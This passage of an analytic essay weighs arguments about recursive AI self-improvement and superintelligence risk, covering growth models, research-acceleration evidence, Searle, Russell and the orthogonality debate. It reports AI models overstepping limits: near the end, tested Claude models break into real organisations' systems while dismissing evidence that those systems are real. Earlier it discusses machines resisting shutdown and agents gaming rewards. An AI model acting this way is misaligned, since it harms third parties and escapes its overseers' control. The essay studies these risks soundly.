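Bostrom expressed the idea as a formula in his 2014 book:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, explains how an explosion could follow. Let *I* be the system's intelligence. Part of the effort comes from people and part from the system itself, so it equals α*I* + β, where β is the people's share. If recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, then

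d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β) / *k*

Once the system does most of the work, doubling its intelligence roughly doubles the speed at which it improves. That is exponential growth.

Benthall objects that recalcitrance may rise too. A system will probably make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for the rest. Suppose that recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, so that it equals γ*I* + δ. As *I* grows, the rate of improvement approaches the constant α/γ. The system then gains about the same amount of intelligence each year, and there is no intelligence explosion.

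Benthall rightly says that this objection isn't decisive. Steady growth without a ceiling still passes every level eventually. Whether growth is steady or explosive also depends on the scale, and Benthall complains that Bostrom never supplied a unit. In chess, for example, every 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points a year improves steadily in rating but exponentially in odds.

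Benthall also argues that a system can't do much to improve its own predictions. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently revise the assumptions it started with except by learning from data, and it has to interact with the world to get more data.

These limits are real for a program that can only edit itself, but AI companies buy more hardware every month, and their agents can run experiments. Knowing that a learning method can't get better than perfect also doesn't tell us how much it can still improve. Language models need far more text than a child needs to learn to talk, which suggests that their learning methods are far from perfect.

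### How much depends on one number

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose AI development goes in rounds, and in each round the latest systems help to build better ones. The first round adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of capability, which is a gain of about 10.5%. Each later gain is *r* times the one before. After *n* rounds, the logarithm has risen by

0.1 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹)

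and capability has grown by *e* to the power of that sum.

| *r* | Growth after 20 rounds | Growth in the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.22-fold | 1.22-fold |
| 0.9 | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.99 | 6.2-fold | about 22,000-fold |
| 1 | 7.4-fold | no limit |
| 1.1 | 307-fold | no limit |

With *r* at 0.5, the gains are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.2, and the process is practically over after half a dozen rounds. With *r* at 1.1, the twentieth gain is about six times the first. Whether the gains shrink or grow depends entirely on *r*, and the model has no term for understanding.

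Sceptics often argue that returns diminish, but the row for 0.99 shows that they can diminish so slowly that the total is still enormous, although reaching it would take hundreds of rounds. Forecasters should be just as careful about the bottom row, because it assumes that *r* stays the same for 20 rounds, and growth that starts out exponential usually meets some limit and levels off.

The model applies only to a kind of capability for which "twice as much" makes sense, and intelligence may not be one. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power. By one measure they give, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's predictions by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

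The model also counts rounds and not years. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and thinks that most forecasters have neglected it. Twenty rounds take 20 years if each lasts a year, but less than two years if each lasts a month. Many forecasters use a continuous equation instead:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*ᵖ

Here *A* is capability. If the exponent *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is greater than 1, the equation has *A* reaching infinity on a definite date. (In rounds of equal length, *r* is above 1 exactly when *p* is.)

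Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, and shows that even approaching it requires faster and faster rounds of improvement, with the time per round shrinking toward zero. For example, if the first round took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. But training runs and experiments take time. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, the curve can still be very steep, but it can't become vertical. Ord also describes growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, a possibility the usual equation leaves out.

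### Judgement and other bottlenecks

The critic's best reply is that machines' lack of understanding is a reason to expect a low *r*. Besides writing code and running experiments, AI research requires choosing worthwhile questions, noticing when a good result comes from a flaw in the test, and knowing when to abandon an idea. If those steps require understanding and machines lack it, people will have to keep doing them, and their speed will limit the speed of the loop.

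Cunningham and colleagues list this possibility among their bottlenecks as a "lack of taste". It fits the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents managed all the engineering but wrote poor papers. This version of the objection is much better than the category claim because it can be tested. It would be wrong if agents started to choose good research questions.

A formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl suggested in the 1960s shows how much a bottleneck matters. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

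1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on coding and analysis and 20 on judgement and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 28 days. Even if AI makes them instant, the project still takes 20 days, so speeding up coding and analysis alone can make the project at most five times faster.

Even within this bound, research could go five times faster, which means ten years of progress in two. The bound also holds only while the other 20 days stay as they are. A later system might take over some of the judgement, and researchers might reorganise their work. If code takes no time to write, for instance, they can try fifty ideas on a small scale instead of guessing in advance which is best. The bound limits the loop for good only if some necessary part of the work can never be automated.

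### Whether ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Besides bottlenecks and physical limits, Thorstad cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much work it takes to find new ideas. Chip density grew exponentially for decades, but only because companies kept hiring more researchers. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

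Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's defence of premise 1. Chalmers pointed out that Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designs nothing much. Thorstad replies that, at best, this shows that a gain in ability can bring a large gain in design at one point in history. The argument needs this to happen in every generation, even as the problems get harder.

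Whether Thorstad's evidence rules out an explosion depends on who does the research. Ord sets out an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is now the stock of ideas, here the efficiency of AI, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers working at once find fewer than twice as many ideas. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of people, growth slows, as Thorstad expects.

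Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Doubling their efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers that the same computers can run, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation makes the total exponent on *A*

*p* = 1 + λ − β

which is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *p* is 1.2 and growth runs away. If β is 0.8, *p* is 0.8 and it doesn't. Bloom's chips show that β is above zero, but that isn't enough to prevent an explosion. For that, ideas would have to get harder to find faster than the growing workforce could make up for it.

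This reply to Thorstad assumes that AI can do all the work and that waiting for experiments doesn't slow it down. A critic who thinks judgement is the bottleneck won't grant that. Ord adds that the equation describes an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The machines get cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but none has to be smarter than the last. In Bostrom's terms, any superintelligence that resulted would be a collective one.

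### AI doing AI research

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, an account of how its researchers use agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

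These are success rates and not a speed-up. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the researcher always tries an agent first, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. If a check takes an hour, the average cost at October's success rate is

1 + (0.54 × 3) = 2.62 hours

which saves about 13%. With a ten-minute check the saving is about 40%. In March, with an hour's checking, using the agent would have taken longer than doing without it. So the same success rate can mean a large gain or almost none, depending on how hard the work is to check. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and tasks of this length are only part of research.

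People's impressions of how fast they work can't replace measurements. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging how much the tools help them.

METR has since tried to measure the speed-up at a whole company, Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewing about 15 of its employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck that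 would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

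Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if progress as a whole has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that:

1. Capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power didn't speed up, the methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
2. To find better methods, researchers need experiments as well as their own work. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes nine times the work. So the work must have sped up between four and nine times.
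3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first. To keep up the faster pace after several months of it, they may now need to work about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12, which agrees with this, but the same sort of impression misled the programmers in METR's trial. Cotra admits that the figure of ten is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on assuming that experiments and researchers matter equally.

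If Cotra is right, the figures partly support both sides. They show that AI speeds up research a great deal, but also that a bottleneck limits the gain, since ten times the work produces only twice the progress. We can't infer *r* from a single doubling. A company that gave all its researchers faster computers would also speed up once, and then its pace would level off. To find out whether gains compound, someone would have to measure the pace again next year and see whether it had risen further. One measured acceleration is very little basis for what Cotra calls a "naive extrapolation" of compounding, which leads to superintelligence within a year.

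### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop can sustain itself. They use elasticities, which say by what percentage one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Better methods affect the discovery of new methods directly, by making the next ones easier or harder to find. They also affect it indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more helpful. Progress speeds up without any extra people or computers if

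direct effect + (effect of methods on AI × effect of AI on discovery) > 1

Suppose a 1% improvement in methods directly speeds up discovery by 0.3% and also makes AI 0.5% more capable. Suppose too that a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1%. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress continues but at a falling rate. A total of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, so this threshold is the same as *r* = 1 in the simple model.

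Cunningham and colleagues then applied their condition to what data they could find. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reported gains, they estimate that a point has been worth about 9% since coding agents appeared. At roughly the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% a point would make research 3.3 times as productive after a year, and 15% would make it seven times as productive. By this estimate the loop fell short of sustaining itself, although they say its strength has been increasing and it might cross the threshold soon.

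Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This isn't independent evidence, because Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on the same model. Cunningham and colleagues' version requires the loop to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Since two careful users of the model get such different answers, its input data must be poor, and both say so. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

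Both estimates date from September 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. If progress there has doubled, a point on the index may now be worth more than 9%. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argued in March that AI's contribution to its own improvement was real and would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but wouldn't lead to a fast takeoff. Nothing published since contradicts that forecast, but the evidence for it has weakened.

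### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By autumn, he thought that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and that it would match or beat the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

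Patel changed sides mainly because of mathematics. In 88 hours, OpenAI's agents had solved a problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel concedes that AI is better at settling well-defined questions than at asking profound ones, but points out that it still solved this problem. And AI companies care less about profound questions than mathematicians do. They want anything that makes training cheaper or models better, even if nobody knows why it works, so they may make a lot of progress through patient trial and error.

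This is a serious answer to the critic who thinks judgement will keep *r* low, because it suggests machines can replace some judgement with persistence. Persistence works best where each trial takes few resources. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, but an idea that improves a small network may fail in a large one, and finding out can take an expensive training run. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they relied on small datasets.

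Patel's follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), takes up an objection from Cindy Wu, who thinks the hard part is choosing what to measure. If developers reward a model for its score on a poor measure of progress, it will learn to raise the score without making real progress. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a network predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

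Patel also defends the link between skill at AI research and other abilities, which is Chalmers's premise 3. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked well for generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and those models then became useful in many other fields. So an AI that was good only at AI research might still discover methods that make its successors good at nearly everything. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the opposite case, in which AI gets steadily better at optimising AI while its broader abilities lag behind. Patel's examples show that methods have often transferred between fields, but they don't show that future methods will.

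*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil, who is sceptical, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil had once told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, and now gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

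Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether improvements in software can keep leading to further improvements while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. For this to happen, AI has to get more out of the same machines, and each gain has to be large enough to produce the next through many rounds. Erdil thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years, and that the evidence so far doesn't justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo expects that AI will probably take over the whole research process in 2027 or soon after, and that progress will then accelerate a great deal.

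Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil appeals to a difference between real and imitation thought. Both accept that an intelligence explosion is possible, and even Erdil's 20% probability is high for an event that would change so much. Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

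## Whether the argument about risk needs intelligence at all

Kokotajlo and Erdil can argue about how soon superintelligence will come without first agreeing on whether machines think. Perhaps the forecast can do without the word "intelligence" altogether. To find out, we can replace it throughout with a plainer phrase, "the capability to bring about outcomes across many tasks". The surpassing argument then becomes:

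1. AI systems can already bring about outcomes across many tasks.
2. They are getting better at this, and at more tasks.
3. Nothing fixes a ceiling on this capability at the human level.
4. So AI will come to exceed people at bringing about outcomes across nearly all tasks.

Sammons, who thinks that machines only simulate intelligence, could accept the new premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 still face the earlier doubts about benchmarks and work that is hard to mark, and the conclusion still requires gains that don't shrink toward zero. These remaining doubts are about what machines will be able to do, and the category-error objection no longer applies.

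Chalmers had made much the same argument in 2010, in a passage quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a forum discussion. He wrote that systems with "apparently superintelligent outputs" would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

We can rewrite the argument that such systems would be dangerous in the same way:

1. AI will come to exceed people at bringing about outcomes across nearly all tasks.
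2. Those tasks include the ones people would rely on to stop a machine.
3. Such a system could work towards outcomes that are terrible for people.
4. So people could suffer terrible outcomes that they were unable to prevent.

The claim that a machine could be hard to stop still holds, but it becomes more specific. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, but anyone in the room could have unplugged it. A machine would be hard to stop if it were good at finding flaws in security software, earning money and persuading people, and had access to the systems and people involved. None of these capabilities or circumstances requires a mind.

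Some claims about superintelligence can't be restated in terms of what a system can bring about. Bostrom's 1997 definition, for example, included wisdom, but a system might be able to bring about almost anything and still choose badly. The new wording can cover advice that people later find to be good, but not the judgement we suppose lies behind it.

If we drop intelligence from the argument, we also lose the claim that the machine would have authority. We have reason to believe a chess engine about a chess position because it is nearly always right, and a medical program could earn the same trust, but being good at producing outcomes gives nobody the right to choose them for others. Finally, we lose the claim that a greater mind than ours will exist. That claim matters a great deal to anyone who hopes for a successor to humanity or wonders whether people could wrong a machine, but the argument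 about danger doesn't depend on it.

### Whether a machine without malice is dangerous

Searle disagreed with this last point. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there was no real danger of their rising up to kill us by themselves. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the argument at length. It runs roughly as follows:

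1. People fear that a superintelligence will have malicious motives.
2. Such motives are a danger only if they are real.
3. Nothing without consciousness has real motives.
4. Computers are not conscious.
5. So the fear is unfounded.

Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* sympathetically summarizes Searle's argument that the most powerful computer in the world has no more desires than a table. It therefore wouldn't want to rule us, and it wouldn't object if we changed its instructions to keep ourselves in charge.

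Hibbard replied that Searle "has this backwards", because the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. Searle had written that if the builders of an artificial brain get its inner processes wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". But a machine's behavior plainly matters to a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, even if it may be irrelevant to someone trying to reproduce a mind. Hibbard points out that Google went to great lengths to make its cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious.

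Hibbard also describes a danger that requires no hostility. A machine built to win people's approval might get more of it by changing the people than by serving them.

Searle was right that a machine that feels nothing can't rebel in the ordinary sense, because rebellion involves resentment. But he also wrote that we can easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone they see, so he accepted that machines without minds can kill, provided that somebody meant them to. His argument leaves out the case that worries Bostrom most, in which people give a machine a harmless objective and it causes harm by the way it pursues it.

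Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whom MIRI quotes, explains how this could happen. Suppose a system is maximising something that depends on only some of the variables under its control. It will often push the others to extremes, and one of those may be something we care about. Imagine, for instance, a program that divides 100 units of water between a factory, which gets *F*, and a river, which gets *R*. The engineers have told it only to make the factory produce as much as possible, and each unit of water yields one unit of goods:

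maximise *F*, where *F* + *R* = 100

The answer is *F* = 100 and *R* = 0, so the river runs dry, although harming the fish is not the program's goal. If the engineers also award two points for each of the river's first 30 units, the highest-scoring division becomes *F* = 70 and *R* = 30, which scores 130 points, compared with 100 for leaving the river dry. In both versions, we can work out what the program will do without asking whether its motives are real.

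Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection in an endnote. He thought a machine could have true intentionality, but that the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

Malice does affect what people should do. Someone who hates you will look for another way to hurt you when the first one fails, whereas the water program would leave the river alone as soon as its objective favoured doing so. Correcting the objective would be enough to stop the program but useless against the person. This is a difference in behaviour, though, so one could look for it in a machine without knowing whether the machine was conscious.

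Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), was not reassured by Searle either, but for a different reason. People already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires, and O'Gorman thinks this is more dangerous than any future machine that really had them.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow also worries less about hostile machines than about people who misuse them or trust them too much. *Computers Don't Want* (Fortnow 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that we can reason about an advanced AI as though it had desires. Fortnow replies that a computer only follows its instructions. If it seems to pursue goals, he argues, that behavior comes from its training and is not evidence of independent agency.

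The fact that a program only follows its instructions explains where its behaviour comes from, but not whether that behaviour is safe. A guard dog that bites only because someone trained it to is still dangerous. Fortnow also mentions Rice's theorem, which says roughly that no general method can tell from a program's code whether its output will have a given property. He uses it to warn against mistaking complexity for desire. But the theorem also makes it less reassuring that a program only follows its instructions, because people may be unable to work out what those instructions will lead to. Engineers can prove that some particular programs are safe, but nobody can yet do this for a large neural network.

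### Agency without intelligence

Fortnow denies that machines are agents, but Floridi calls them agents and denies only that they are intelligent. Floridi (2023) wrote in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, "We have liberated agency from intelligence". Unlike a sea wave, which also affects the world, a language model that developers train on feedback can learn to improve its effects, and Floridi thinks it does so without understanding anything.

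Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date, such as ChatGPT's failure in early 2023 to say who the only daughter of Laura's mother was. But his view doesn't depend on such failures. According to Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of a more recent lecture, Floridi now describes AI systems as solving problems and carrying "significant consequences" without "any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Floridi agrees with the critics about intelligence, yet this description is close to the substitution test. A person can therefore deny that machines are intelligent and still take their effects very seriously.

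Floridi doesn't expect superintelligence because he thinks AI is capable where people have adapted the surroundings to it but struggles with tasks such as tying shoes or ironing shirts. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's work, explains this with a dishwasher, which washes dishes well because people have built a closed box around the job. If Floridi is right, AI will be powerful only inside the box. But banking, publishing and much of the control of industry already run on computers, so the box is very large, and a system could empty a bank account without being able to do physical tasks such as ironing.

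Others doubt that agency and intelligence can come apart so cleanly. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that an agent can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing its surroundings and its own state
- pursuing goals
- estimating how good the results of each possible action would be
- choosing between actions
- planning, and keeping track of how the plan is going
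- learning when results differ from what it expected
- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both have a little of this. Chai and Railton argue that intelligence developed along with agency in nature, because creatures find out that they were wrong by acting. They see the same pattern in AlphaZero, which improved as its developers removed human input and let it learn from games against itself. On this view, a system that acts more widely and learns from the results will become more intelligent.

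Part of the disagreement is verbal. Floridi denies that machines understand, while Chai and Railton use "intelligence" to mean flexible problem-solving. Both sides agree that machines can act effectively, which is what matters for danger. Chai and Railton see a distinctive risk in the last of the seven capacities, because the independence that makes a machine useful also reduces people's control over it. A driverless taxi, for example, would be useless if its passenger had to specify every action, and it can't consult anyone in the half-second before a crash.

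*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes both halves of Floridi's view. It denies that language models lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents, proposing to reserve that word for entities that things can be "up to". This narrower meaning helps people decide who is responsible, because if nothing was up to the machine, its makers or users have to answer for what it did. It doesn't change how much damage the machine caused.

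### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different complaint, that the argument about danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
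2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that we can't infer a system's goals from how intelligent it is. For example, someone who could foresee the result of every move would be equally good at ordinary chess and at suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole Earth, including the people, into paperclips.

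Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but say that each is true in a different sense of "intelligence". The claim that AI will surpass us concerns general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human mental abilities and more of the same kind. The claim that AI could have any goal concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If so, the argument is invalid because it uses one word in two senses, as does the argument that feathers are light, nothing light is dark, and so no feather is dark.

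They then test whether either sense of intelligence could serve in both premises, starting with general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could reconsider that goal. A machine that greatly exceeded us in virtually every domain would presumably be better at this than we are, so it becomes doubtful that the machine could keep its goal no matter what the goal was.

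Suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. Programs that play Go better than anyone already exist, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account things outside the game, such as money, electricity and its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a program able to consider so much would be more like the general, and ask why it wouldn't also question whether its goal was worth pursuing.

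In their example, under the usual argument, an improved Go program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this distinction arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the program could consider both thoughts but might accept only the first. Intelligence includes rejecting false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a program that cares only about Go, "more important" means more useful for winning at Go, and by that measure nothing is more important than winning.

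The same reasoning would lead the machine to keep its goal. To compare two goals, it needs a standard for judging them, and the only one it has is the goal it already pursues. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, and keeping its current goal would almost always lead to more. Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then agree to change, because that would result in more paperclips.

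Häggström admits that this is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine could have such a fixed goal. The assumption would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. Even then, if the objective truth were that pleasure should be maximized, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that experienced pleasure more efficiently.

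The last of these claims has philosophical support. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics favoured some version of the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. But Dung argues that this wouldn't protect anyone, because philosophers who hold the view are defining what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

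Dung also offers evidence from training. Developers can train similar systems to maximise almost any reward, and some video-game programs have become excellent at collecting points by circling forever instead of playing as intended. These programs are clearly skilled without having sensible goals. Dung leaves open whether this could also be true of a system that can do almost everything, because perhaps only some rewards could produce such broad ability.

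*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that a mind could have just any goal, but it gives us little reason to expect its goals to be good. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo has values that suit its needs, and it pushes the other eggs out of the nest.

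The argument about danger needs much less than the orthogonality thesis. It needs only the claims that a very capable system *could* have some harmful goal and that it could escape control. Human history suggests that the first is possible, since Hitler could reflect on his goals as well as most people. When Cannon invited criticism in the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a reader objected that few of those who worry about AI think it would certainly escape control. The reply conceded that "definitely" was the paper's intended meaning and that perhaps the argument didn't require this.

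If both premises use "capability", the word has the same meaning in each. Müller and Cannon could still say that capability across nearly all tasks includes ethical reasoning. It does include giving excellent answers to ethical questions, but a system can give those answers without acting on them, as a fraudster can pass an exam in business ethics. Their charge does count against anyone who imagines a machine with every human ability, including our habit of rethinking our aims, but assumes without argument that it will never rethink its own.

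Müller and Cannon grant that instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this would be due to superintelligence. Dung thinks it plausible that a machine could overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important domains, so the danger may not require superiority at nearly everything.

### Which properties of the gorilla carry over

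In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom attributed people's power over other animals to intelligence and said that more intelligent machines "could be very powerful relative to us". His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what people do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that listeners get a picture of helplessness but no account of what would cause it. Brock wants interviewers to ask which properties of the animal the guest is attributing to the software, and how anyone established them.

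It is a fair demand, and we can try to meet it by listing what gave people their power over gorillas:

| What people had | Whether machines could have it |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge that builds up over generations | Yes. Developers can copy what one system has learned into another |
| Cooperation in large numbers | Yes. Developers already run agents in large teams |
| Tools such as axes and guns | Partly. Agents write software, but need people or robots for physical work |
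| A need for land and food | Not hunger, but many tasks take land, power and money |
| No dependence on gorillas | Not now. People supply the electricity and chips, and do the repairs |

The list includes neither hatred nor consciousness. A farmer who clears a forest to plant crops may never think about the gorillas in it. But gorillas didn't build us and never controlled our food supply, so the last row supports Brock. A machine would have to overcome its dependence on people by persuading them, paying them or replacing them. Forecasters who think it could do so have to explain how, because being clever isn't enough.

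Brock accepts that agents can do destructive work, but insists on the difference between a goal in the engineer's sense and a goal that someone cares about. If a machine resisted being switched off, that wouldn't prove that anything inside it feared death. But the resistance wouldn't require fear. In Russell's example, a machine that has to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", so resisting would serve its goal.

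### Harm during tests in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

Anthropic found that the models had pursued only the exercises they were set. It found no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide what they had done. It criticised them for recklessness, because they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm, and for biased reasoning, because they tended to dismiss signs that their surroundings were real. Searle could correctly say that there was no sign of malice, but the organisations still had intruders in their systems.

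Anthropic first suggested that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, as the models had written in their reasoning. It later regretted making such a strong claim on that evidence alone. For the new assessment, its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence to see how they would behave. Making the surroundings look more real had little effect on one model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model became much less likely to continue the attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

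Ryle judged a soldier's skill similarly, by how the soldier would shoot in other conditions. Developers can use such experiments to predict and correct a model's behaviour without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

The incidents are weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop a more capable system. People had mistakenly connected the models to the internet and had run them without the safeguards that released models have. Fortnow could fairly call this misplaced trust. One model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the systems were real, although it usually continued when the researchers reran the episode.

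### What "superhuman" implies about humans

One can accept all these dangers and still object to the word "superhuman", as Vallor (2024) does in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She agrees that building powerful but unreliable AI into vital infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that governments urgently need to control it better. But at a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection becomes superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver".

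Vallor argues that the word implicitly redefines what a human is. If a machine can exceed a human being just by solving problems faster, then a human being is only a problem solver. OpenAI's charter could lead to a similar redefinition, since it defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition would not count a father sitting up all night with a sick child. As Brock notes, it may be a sensible target for a company that sells automation, but nobody has shown that it measures intelligence or human benefit.

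Forecasters could drop the word "intelligence" without weakening their argument. They could say that they expect AI to be "better than people at nearly all tasks", which doesn't imply that a person is a collection of tasks. That phrase still needs some care, because for some activities it matters who does them. A widower hoping for a call from his daughter would still want it to be from her, even if a machine did better than her on every test of conversation.
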